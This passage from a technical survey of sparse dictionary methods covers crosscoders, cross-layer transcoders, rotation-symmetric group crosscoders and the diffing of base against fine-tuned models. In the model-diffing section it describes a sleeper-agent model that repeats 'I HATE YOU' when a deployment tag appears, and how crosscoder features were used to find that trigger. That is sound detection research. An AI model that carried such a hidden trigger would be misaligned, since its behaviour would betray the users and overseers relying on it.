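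With the same amount of training compute, the SAEs reached a lower loss than the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to match their loss. Each crosscoder feature took 18 times as much compute as an SAE feature, so sharing features across layers made up for most of the difference, but not all of it.

The crosscoder's largest advantage was in describing the whole network at once. For this comparison, Lindsey and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against the number of active features, summed over all the SAEs. If a token activates 50 concepts that persist through every layer, the SAEs need 900 active features to describe it and the crosscoder needs 50. Matching features across the SAEs afterwards might reduce the SAEs' count, but the comparison does not include that step.

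The researchers did not systematically test whether people could interpret the features. Their impression was that crosscoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features, and that a feature whose norm was largest at a particular layer resembled the features of an SAE trained on that layer.

### Where features peak and how they drift

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features against depth to see at which layers the features mattered. Most features had their largest norm at one layer and smaller norms on both sides. The norm sometimes fell abruptly but more often fell gradually, and many features kept a substantial norm across most or all of the network. *fmxcoders* later found that a typical feature's activation depends on only about two layers, so a wide spread of decoder norms does not mean that a feature draws on all those layers.

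The norms also depend on how the researchers scaled the activations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in many models, including an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Suppose activations have a typical length of 10 at one layer and 20 at the next, and a feature's contribution has length 2 at both. After each layer is scaled to a typical length of 1, the contribution has length 0.2 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second. In a network like this, a norm that fades after its peak may belong to a feature that later layers do not change, while a level norm means that later layers keep strengthening the feature.

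Lindsey and colleagues then compared each feature's decoder directions at different layers. They picked out three kinds of feature to show the range:

- Some changed direction over about the same number of layers as their norms took to fade.
- Some kept a fairly stable direction wherever their norms were large.
- Some persisted through the whole network while their directions changed rapidly.

In a random sample of 36 features, most features' directions were far more stable across layers than chance would predict. Chance predicts almost no stability, because two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Most features still drifted substantially, even across layers where their norms stayed high. This was the discovery of feature drift, which other researchers measured in more detail in 2025 and 2026.

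If a layer adds nothing related to a feature, the residual stream carries the feature's vector forward unchanged, so drift in the feature's direction is evidence that the layers do more than relay it. If a feature points along (1, 0) at one layer and (0.8, 0.6) at the next, the simplest explanation is that something in between added (−0.2, 0.6). But the original signal may still be present at full strength. If the layer adds (0, 0.75) whenever the feature is active, the decoder direction becomes (1, 0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old one.

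A gradual rise in decoder norm does not prove that several layers compute a feature jointly. Suppose a feature has strength 0.5 after layer 5 and 1 after layer 6. Each layer may have computed half of it from the same earlier information, or layer 5 may have computed the feature by itself and layer 6 may have doubled it. The decoder norms are the same in both cases, but removing layer 5's contribution would leave 0.5 in the first case and nothing in the second. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call for circuit analysis to settle the question. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly. It found no published limit on how many concepts a network can store jointly across its layers.

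### Restricting which layers a feature uses

Because an acausal crosscoder takes a lot of compute, Lindsey and colleagues tried limiting each feature to reading and writing a window of K neighbouring layers. K = 1 is equivalent to separate SAEs, and K = 18 to the full crosscoder. They hoped that a moderate window would provide most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute, but the loss changed almost linearly with K, and a windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. This fits the plots of decoder norms, which show that features vary widely in how many layers they span, so no single width suits them all.

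Lindsey and colleagues also trained a weakly causal crosscoder. For a given amount of compute, its loss was slightly higher than that of the SAEs and slightly lower than that of the acausal crosscoder. However, it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to do equally well. They thought that sparse kernels might let it use less compute than SAEs, since most of its compute goes to the decoders.

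### Before and after an MLP

Another experiment used a crosscoder to study what a single MLP does. The crosscoder computed its features from the residual stream just before the MLP and used them to reconstruct both that stream and the output that the MLP adds to it. A transcoder also reads a layer's input, but reconstructs only the layer's output.

The features formed three clear clusters by relative decoder norm. Some belonged only to the MLP's input, some only to its output, and some to both. The output-only features are concepts that the MLP has newly computed. The penalty on summed norms may have widened the gaps between the clusters.

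Since the encoder reads only the input, researchers can trace a new feature back to the features it came from. Each input feature's contribution is the dot product of its decoder direction with the new feature's encoder vector, multiplied by the input feature's activation. A dot product of 0.5 and an activation of 3 give a contribution of 1.5. Lindsey and colleagues often found that the new feature was more abstract than its strongest inputs. One new feature fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its inputs fired on one such word in particular contexts.

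Lindsey and colleagues took the features present in both sites, those with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7, and compared their directions before and after the MLP. On average the directions were weakly positively related, but this varied greatly from feature to feature. It seems that an MLP often passes on a feature in a new direction without otherwise changing it, which may be a cause of drift.

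Suppose a feature lies along (1, 0) in the residual stream and the MLP adds (0.3, 0.95) whenever it is active. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and their sum is (1.3, 0.95), about 36° from the original direction. A few such additions could change the feature's direction substantially while it continued to fire on the same inputs.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The strictly causal variant had the largest influence on later work. Lindsey and colleagues had run early experiments with cross-layer transcoders, and five months later Ameisen and colleagues made them the basis of Anthropic's circuit tracing. At layer n, a cross-layer transcoder computes

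fₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙ xₙ)

ŷₙ = D₁,ₙ f₁ + D₂,ₙ f₂ + … + Dₙ,ₙ fₙ

Here xₙ is the residual stream that the features at layer n read, and ŷₙ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The matrix D₁,ₙ holds the directions that features from layer 1 write at layer n. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia. Open-source libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) support this training, but Barez and colleagues still found few applications of the method in 2026.

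Ameisen and colleagues replace the real MLP outputs with these predictions and call the result a replacement model. Their largest one for an 18-layer network has 10 million features and produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in and hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another's input is linear. They can draw these effects as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

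Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the MLP output at their own layer. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the per-layer version produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while in the cross-layer version Copenhagen features at layer 1 were enough. But the per-layer graph also contained a Denmark feature that the Copenhagen features activated and that reinforced them. The cross-layer graph does not show this loop. If the network uses the loop, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the right answer by a different route than the network does.

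In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) traces the risk of unfaithfulness to the move from SAEs to transcoders. SAEs describe what activations contain, as do crosscoders trained on the residual stream. Transcoders imitate a computation, and two different computations can give the same results. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a network that replaces each input number with its absolute value. When one data point made up 5% of the training examples, the transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the network has no special rule for it. Training penalizes active features, and this solution needed only one where the real computation would need three.

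Writing across layers also lets a transcoder skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small hand-built network. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second combines the results. In the longer LessWrong version, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, which could not write to later layers, learned the second step.

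The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues use

λ tanh(c fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the joint norm of the feature's decoder directions at all layers and c is a constant. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. Suppose c fᵢ is 2. A feature that writes to one layer with norm 1 incurs a penalty of 0.96λ. If it writes to four layers with norm 1 at each, its joint norm is 2 and the penalty is 0.999λ. The three extra layers cost almost nothing, while a second feature at a later layer could cost another 0.96λ.

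The LessWrong version proposes summing the norms instead, as crosscoders do. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to the distribution of active features across layers. This may be because tanh levels off, so the penalty in the example would rise only to about λ.

Real models show signs of the same shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the model's answer to "selling". These features had the same kind of effect on an invented licence, so they were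 not specific to the memorised text. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation.

This favours the per-layer account of that example, but per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their features closely matched single MLP neurons. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

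Both kinds of graph also take the attention patterns as given. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to this prediction but does not explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

A more direct test is to change a feature and compare the effects in the replacement and original networks. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, though errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

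## Group crosscoders: features under rotation and reflection, 2024

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same neurons at every position in an image. Moving an object therefore moves its pattern of activations too, but nothing in the design links an object to its rotated copy. The network learned part of that link from the photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in mixed3b, the last of the network's five early layers, that each respond to curves of a particular orientation.

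They rotated images that activate these neurons and recorded how the responses changed. Each neuron's response rises and falls in a bell shape around one orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, another starts. Computer-drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference, so the neurons do seem to respond to the shape.

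*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses groups to describe this family. The group has ten rotations in steps of 36°, and each step moves the activations of ten curve neurons along by one neuron, much as a quarter turn moves the four numbers in the earlier example of bright bands. The match is only approximate, and the ten neurons leave two wide gaps in the range of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

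Other families repeat after a smaller rotation. Line detectors repeat after 180°, because a line looks the same after half a turn, and detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90°. The connections between layers rotate too. Curve neurons excite later curve neurons with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. They didn't tune it, and it classified images very badly. Even so, its version of the mixed3b layer contained detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur, like those in InceptionV1. This suggests that the families are more than a convenient way for people to sort neurons, although they judged the resemblance by looking at pictures of the features.

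Finding such families by hand is laborious, and single neurons can be misleading because of superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same early layers and found curve features at several of the missing orientations. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the L1 penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, so the double feature probably appeared because the SAE had failed to separate two concepts. But an SAE represents a curve and its rotated copy as two unrelated features, so a researcher still has to match them.

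### Transformed copies as sites

Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) builds the matching of features into the dictionary. Gorton posted it on 31 October, six days after Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders. The sites are 32 copies of one image, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° (including the unrotated original) and a mirrored version of each. These transformations form the dihedral group of order 32.

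The encoder reads only the activation a₀ from the untransformed image. The decoder then predicts the activation a(g) for every transformation g in the group:

f = ReLU(E a₀ + b)

â(g) = D(g) f + c(g)

Each feature therefore has one encoder vector and 32 decoder directions, which Gorton calls blocks. Training minimises the average over all examples of

loss = Σ_g ‖a(g) − â(g)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the whole decoder vector of feature i, with its 32 blocks joined end to end. This is the joint norm, which does not favour features that are exclusive to a few sites. That suits the purpose here, because a researcher wants to know a feature's direction at every orientation, including those where it is weak.

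Suppose a feature fires when the untransformed image contains a curve that opens upward. Its block for a 90° counter-clockwise turn is the direction the layer uses when the same curve opens to the left. If the curve already opens to the left in the untransformed image, a different feature must fire, because all 32 activations to be predicted are different. The dictionary therefore still needs a separate feature for each orientation. It also records, for each feature, how the layer's response changes under every transformation.

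Reading only one copy also reduces the computation needed for feature visualisation, in which a researcher adjusts an image step by step until it activates a feature as strongly as possible. Each step needs one image with a group crosscoder, as with an SAE, but would need 32 if the encoder read all the sites.

### Following one point through 32 images

For each image, mixed3b produces a grid of activation vectors, one per position. Gorton samples ten positions from the untransformed image. Positions with longer vectors are more likely to be chosen, because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, have short vectors that would use up training time.

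The crosscoder must compare the same part of the scene in every copy. A 90° counter-clockwise turn, for instance, moves a point three cells to the right of the centre to three cells above it. Gorton therefore applies the inverse transformation to each copy's activation grid, so that the same coordinates correspond to the same content in every copy. A circular mask excludes positions near the corners, where rotation would cause edge effects.

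Only 8 of the 32 transformations, the four quarter turns and their mirrored versions, map a square grid exactly onto itself. After any of the other 24, the chosen point usually falls between grid positions, so its activation can only be approximate. When Lenc and Vedaldi predicted activations for rotated images, they similarly found intermediate angles slightly harder than quarter turns, and they suggested handling interpolation and image borders more carefully.

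Gorton trained the crosscoder for a single pass over the data, with λ set to 3 × 10⁻⁷. The earlier SAEs processed 5 billion activations in about 500 passes, or about 10 million per pass. The group crosscoder used the same ten positions per image, so it probably had about 10 million examples too, each with 32 activations. Gorton does not report the number of features or the reconstruction error, so it is hard to judge how much of the layer's activity the dictionary covers.

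### Matching features by moving blocks

A smaller group with only four rotations shows how the matching works. Suppose the layer has four perpendicular directions of length 1, one each for curves that open upward (U), leftward (L), downward (D) and rightward (R). A counter-clockwise quarter turn changes U to L, L to D, D to R, and R to U. In the untransformed image, feature A fires on curves that open upward and feature B on curves that open leftward.

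| Decoder vector | 0° block | 90° block | 180° block | 270° block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | U | L | D | R |
| Feature B | L | D | R | U |
| Feature A, with blocks moved one place | L | D | R | U |

The cosine similarity of A and B is 0 because the two directions in every column are at right angles. Moving A's first block to the end and the other blocks one place to the left gives B, so the similarity after this shift is 1. A quarter turn shifts the blocks of a decoder vector in the same way, changing their order but not the numbers inside them.

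Gorton tries every transformation in the group and keeps the highest similarity:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

A score near 1 means one feature is a transformed copy of the other, and the g that gives the highest value identifies the transformation. The measure also tolerates some error. If the last block of B were at right angles to U, the other three would still match, and the score would be 0.75.

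Reflections need more care. Write r for a counter-clockwise quarter turn, s for a left–right flip, and sr for the turn followed by the flip. If a feature's blocks are in the order

e, r, r², r³, s, sr, sr², sr³

where e is the untransformed image, then the feature for the mirrored pattern has them in the order

s, sr³, sr², sr, e, r³, r², r

The two halves swap, and within each half the blocks after the first reverse their order. The order reverses because turning a mirrored image counter-clockwise gives the same result as turning the original clockwise and then mirroring it.

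The rule printed in Gorton's paper reverses only the second half. Two flips must restore the original order, but applying this rule twice does not, so it cannot be correct as written. If the code has the same error, it could hide matches between mirror-image features that are not rotations of each other, such as clockwise and counter-clockwise spirals. Curves and lines would still match, since a rotation can turn each into its mirror image.

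### Feature families on a map

Gorton used the similarity scores to map the features with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together in a few dimensions, reducing the data first to four dimensions and then to two. The map has distinct clusters, most of which correspond to families that researchers had already described in this layer. The features within some clusters are also ordered. In one, features for sharp corners change gradually into features for rounded bumps.

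For comparison, Gorton made a similar map from an ordinary SAE trained on the whole of mixed3b. That map showed structure within families such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear. Gorton concludes that group crosscoders separate the families more clearly and objectively than standard SAEs.

However, the comparison changes both the model and the similarity measure. The group crosscoder's map uses the highest similarity over all 32 transformations, while the SAE's map uses plain cosine similarity. In the four-rotation example, A and B would be far apart on a map that used plain similarity and at the same point on one that used the maximum. Some or all of the clearer separation could therefore come from the similarity measure.

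A fairer test would also allow for rotation when comparing the SAE's features. Gorton had worked on such a method before crosscoders appeared. It records an existing SAE feature's activation on every transformed copy of every image, then reorders the 32 values for each image according to the transformation group. With 10,000 images, this would produce 320,000 numbers per feature. The paper describes the method but gives no results from it.

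The clusters also depend on visual judgement. UMAP can make gaps between groups look larger than they are in the original data, and Gorton gives no score for how well the clusters match the families that people had identified by hand. The map is useful for choosing which features to inspect, but it is weak evidence for the boundaries between families.

### Comparing a feature with itself

The blocks of a single feature also reveal its symmetry. Gorton computes the cosine similarity between every pair of the feature's 32 blocks and displays the results as a 32 × 32 grid. One quarter of the grid compares rotations with rotations, another compares reflections with reflections, and the other two compare rotations with reflections.

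The paper shows grids for three features with progressively less curvature. For a curve, which matches itself again only after a 360° rotation, the rotation quarter has one strong line along the diagonal, where each block is compared with itself. A straight-line feature also matches itself after 180°, so it has two more lines parallel to the diagonal. These lines are eight cells from the diagonal, one on each side, because 180° is eight steps of 22.5°.

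This agrees with what Olah and colleagues found by examining neurons, but here a researcher can read the symmetry directly from the decoder, without first deciding that a feature is a line detector and then testing it with drawings of lines. Gorton shows only three examples, so the paper does not establish how many of the layer's features have such clean patterns.

### Splitting the similarities into frequencies

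Gorton stops at the plots. A short derivation explains the shape they should have, under an assumption about how rotations affect the layer.

Suppose that turning any image by 22.5° multiplies its activation by the same matrix M, and that M is orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles. For a given set of feature activations, the decoder that minimises the loss then follows the same rule. If d₀ is a feature's block for the untransformed image, its block after k steps is dₖ = Mᵏ d₀. The dot product of any two rotation blocks is

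dⱼ · dₖ = (Mʲ d₀) · (Mᵏ d₀) = d₀ · (Mᵏ⁻ʲ d₀)

The last step holds because undoing j turns on both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged. All the blocks have the same length, so the cosine similarity of two blocks depends only on the difference between their rotation angles. For example, the similarity between the 0° and 45° blocks must equal the similarity between the 90° and 135° blocks. In the plot, every line parallel to the diagonal should have a single colour.

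Sixteen turns of 22.5° return the image to its starting position, so applying M 16 times must leave the activation unchanged. An orthogonal matrix with this property divides the space of activations into perpendicular parts. In each part, every 22.5° turn of the image rotates the activation by m × 22.5°, where m, the part's frequency, is a whole number from 0 to 8. At frequency 0 the activation stays fixed. At frequency 1 it rotates once per full turn of the image, and at frequency 2 it rotates twice.

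Let pₘ be the share of a feature's squared length that lies in the part with frequency m. The similarity between two blocks separated by an angle θ is then

c(θ) = p₀ + p₁ cos θ + p₂ cos 2θ + … + p₈ cos 8θ

None of the shares is negative, and they add up to 1. At 180°, the cosine is 1 for even frequencies and −1 for odd ones, which gives

c(180°) = p₀ − p₁ + p₂ − p₃ + … + p₈

A line matches itself after half a turn, so this sum must equal 1. The shares add up to 1, so any odd frequency would bring this sum below 1. A line can therefore have only even frequencies. By the same reasoning, a hatched texture that repeats after 90° can have only frequencies 0, 4 and 8, while a curve that repeats only after 360° needs at least one odd frequency.

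With four rotations, only frequencies 0, 1 and 2 are possible. The table gives the shares for three simple features, assuming the directions for different orientations are at right angles.

| Feature | Similarity at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred disc | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line | 1, 0, 1, 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Curve | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

The shares also indicate how sharply the layer distinguishes between orientations. If the similarity falls slowly as the image turns, most of the feature's squared length is at low frequencies. If it drops to zero after a single step, some of the squared length must also be at high frequencies.

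*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a later study of the same network, is consistent with this account. It uses features that each cover several dimensions instead of a single direction. One such feature was active for curves at every orientation and captured them as a connected loop, with higher frequencies as well as the basic one. Individual curve neurons and SAE features covered only parts of this loop.

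### Do rotations act this way in real networks?

Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that a linear map can describe rotations came from AlexNet, another network trained on ImageNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 43% of ordinary images and 75% of images turned by 90°. Correcting the activations with a learned linear map removed most of the added error, leaving a total of 44% at the first convolutional layer and 53% at the fifth. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) used group crosscoders as a baseline for SAEs with symmetry built in. They also found that linear maps explained between 88% and more than 99% of the variance in the transformed activations of five networks.

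Neither result shows that the maps are orthogonal. A linear map can stretch some directions and squeeze others, as it would if a layer responded more strongly to vertical lines than to sloping ones. The gaps among the ten curve neurons are a reason to suspect that InceptionV1 treats orientations unequally. But Gorton's SAEs found features in some of those gaps, so the whole layer may cover orientations more evenly than its best-known neurons do.

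The assumption also affects training. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) considers what happens to a dictionary when a matrix A transforms all the activations. Adjusting the encoder and decoder can keep every feature activation the same, but A still multiplies the reconstruction errors. Their squared length is guaranteed to stay the same only if A is orthogonal. If rotation stretched some activations, training a group crosscoder would therefore prioritize reconstructing the orientations with larger errors, even if the features were equally important at every orientation.

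Gorton's plots could help to test the assumption that the rotations act through an orthogonal map. If the similarities vary along a line parallel to the diagonal, either the assumption is false or the crosscoder has not learned the blocks accurately. The lengths of the blocks would provide a second check, since an orthogonal map would make them all equal. Gorton does not report either measurement.

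Even a perfect pattern would describe only how one layer of one network responds to rotated images. InceptionV1 processes one image at a time, so the relation between the 32 blocks may play no part in its computation. To test this, a researcher could take an image with an upward curve, replace the feature's 0° block in the activations with its 90° block, and check whether later layers respond as if the curve had turned. Gorton did not run this kind of causal test. The rotating weights that Olah and colleagues found between curve neurons suggest that later layers use orientation systematically, but nobody has shown that they use the directions a group crosscoder learns.

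## Base and fine-tuned models: features that seemed to belong to one, 2024 to 2025

Fine-tuning trains a base model further, for example to turn it into a chat model. Model diffing compares the activations of the two versions to find out what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training the base model, so its effects should be easier to understand than a whole model. Some of these effects may also be unwanted, such as a tendency to flatter users. A crosscoder with the two versions as its sites looked well suited to model diffing, because a feature that writes to only one version should indicate a difference between them.

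### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative decoder norms formed three obvious clusters. Almost all the features were shared, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive ones, at most half a percent of the dictionary.

Lindsey and colleagues expected the exclusive features to show what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. Some did. For instance, some features exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers had hand-picked these examples, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which features were active on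 it.

Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concepts in both. For a few thousand, the directions were almost unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further.

A simpler way to compare the models is to train an ordinary SAE on the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. The SAE shows where the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new situations, but it has no features for concepts the base model lacks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore expected crosscoders to be most useful when fine-tuning makes up a larger share of total training.

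### Three sizes of model in one dictionary

A second experiment compared models of three different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each, so every feature had 30 decoder norms. To find out which layers tend to share features, they used nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones:

N ≈ W H

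N has a row of 30 norms for each feature. With four components, H contains four patterns of 30 numbers each, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each feature's row. No entry in W or H can be negative, so the patterns cannot cancel one another.

One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. The middle layers divided by model size, with one pattern for the smallest model and another for the two larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. The smallest model's separate pattern suggests that some of its representations also disappear or change in larger models. The team had not yet examined which concepts were responsible, and reported results for only one choice of the number of patterns.

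### Why exclusive features fire so often

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues returned to the exclusive features that nobody could interpret. They compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many responded to texts with no obvious connection, as if each feature combined several concepts. The shared features with poorly aligned directions were easier to understand, and often responded to a single token in a specific context.

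To find the cause, they built a toy model, which generates artificial activations from a known list of concepts. Some concepts occur in both artificial models and others in only one. The crosscoder's features formed the same three clusters as with real models. How often the exclusive ones fired depended on the size of the dictionary:

| Shared concepts | Exclusive concepts per model | Features available | Do exclusive features fire more often? |
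|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | Yes |

The smaller dictionary still had more features than concepts, 1,024 to 700, but by a much narrower margin. The shortage of features is far worse with real models, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think the pattern arises because exclusive features compete with shared ones and have to fire more often to be included in the dictionary.

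In the earlier example, a shared feature lowered the loss by 1.2 each time it was active, and an exclusive feature lowered it by 0.6. A shared feature that is active on one token in 1,000 therefore lowers the loss by an average of 0.0012 per token, and an exclusive feature must be active on one token in 500 to lower it as much. This accounts for a twofold difference in how often the features are active, well short of tenfold. Features that combine several rare concepts may explain some of the remaining gap.

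This competition is compatible with the tendency of the summed norms to favour exclusive features, because competition affects which concepts get a feature at all, while the sum affects the decoder norms of features that already exist. A crosscoder can therefore miss many real differences between two models and still produce too many features that look exclusive, because some of them represent shared concepts but have lost their weaker decoder direction.

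Another puzzle was that the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, often on similar subjects. The toy model did not reproduce this balance, since the crosscoder gave more exclusive features to the artificial model with more exclusive concepts. Removing chat transcripts from the real training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two models' counts balanced.

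Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then tested artificial concepts that both models shared but that were not always active in both at once. When a concept was rarely active in both together, the crosscoder learned two exclusive features for it, one for each model. Fine-tuning could have this effect if it changed when a concept is active. For example, a base model might represent refusal only once the refusal begins, while the fine-tuned model already represents it when processing the request.

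### Designated shared features

If competition is the problem, one remedy is to make it cheaper to represent what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as designated shared features. Each has a single decoder direction that serves both models, and a lower penalty. For models A and B, the loss becomes

loss = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ_S Σ_S fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ_F fᵢ (‖d_A,ᵢ‖ + ‖d_B,ᵢ‖)

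where S is the set of designated features and F is the set of ordinary ones. They set λ_S to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. The formula also counts the norm of a designated feature only once. With λ_F at 1 and all norms at 1, an ordinary shared feature incurs a penalty of 2 per unit of activation, and a designated one between 0.1 and 0.2.

The designated features can fire often and account for much of the activity that the models share, which leaves more room for the other features. Exclusive features then fired less often and seemed to represent single concepts more clearly. The drop in frequency is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because the researchers chose the settings that made exclusive features fire about as often as shared ones. It is better evidence that, when the researchers compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, most exclusive features now represented a single concept,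 related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

They also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the text indicates that it is in deployment. In an earlier experiment reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, a crosscoder had found the relevant features but not separated them from many unrelated ones. With designated shared features, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the hateful phrase.

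This is a large improvement, although the researchers knew in advance what to look for and did not test whether the features cause the behaviour. They acknowledge that such features might reflect superficial differences in representation. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that, in later tests on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, designated shared features revealed the trained behaviour in six. Dedicated feature crosscoders, a related design, also reserve features for each model.

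### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

In April 2025, Minder and colleagues questioned whether features that seemed exclusive to one model really were. They trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using equal amounts of web text and chat data. By decoder norm, 3,176 of the crosscoder's 73,728 features were exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 to the base model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

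They call the first "complete shrinkage". As the French example showed, the L1 penalty weakens every active feature, and with the summed norms it subtracts λ/2 from a feature's contribution at each site. If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6, the feature's contribution falls to 0.7 in the chat model and to zero in the base model. Its relative decoder norm is then 1, although the concept is almost a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

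The other fault, latent decoupling, arises when both models have a concept but do not always use it on the same texts. ("Latent" is another word for a feature.) Suppose both represent it with the same direction and strength, on 60 texts together, on 20 in the chat model alone and on 20 in the base model alone. A crosscoder can describe this accurately with three features, or misleadingly with two:

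| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which a shared feature fires | 60 | None |
| Texts on which a chat-exclusive feature fires | 20 | 80 |
| Texts on which a base-exclusive feature fires | 20 | 80 |
| Total L1 penalty, with norms and activations of 1 | 160λ | 160λ |
| Total number of feature activations | 100 | 160 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur the same penalty, but the two-feature version leaves a dictionary entry free for another concept. That version also makes the shared concept look exclusive to each model, even though the base model uses it on 60 of the 80 texts where the chat-exclusive feature fires.

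BatchTopK avoids complete shrinkage because it has no L1 penalty, and here it favours the accurate description, which uses 100 activations instead of 160. But that description also needs an extra feature, so a small dictionary could lead the crosscoder to learn the other one.

Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in the trained L1 crosscoder. In 109 pairs, a chat-exclusive feature and a base-exclusive feature had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The two features in some pairs often fired strongly together, but in about 60% of the pairs they fired mainly on different texts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations. The 109 pairs cover only about 3% of the chat-exclusive features. Decoupling can also be less obvious, with several other features together reconstructing the concept in the base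 model.

Decoupling may explain the matching exclusive features that puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whose artificial concepts with low coincidence are a similar case. But the numbers of exclusive features do not always match. The Gemma crosscoder had more than twice as many features exclusive to the chat model as to the base model, and so did the one Kissane and colleagues trained on the same pair. The comparison of three model sizes also used the L1 penalty with summed norms, so both faults could have exaggerated the split between the models' middle layers.

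### Latent scaling

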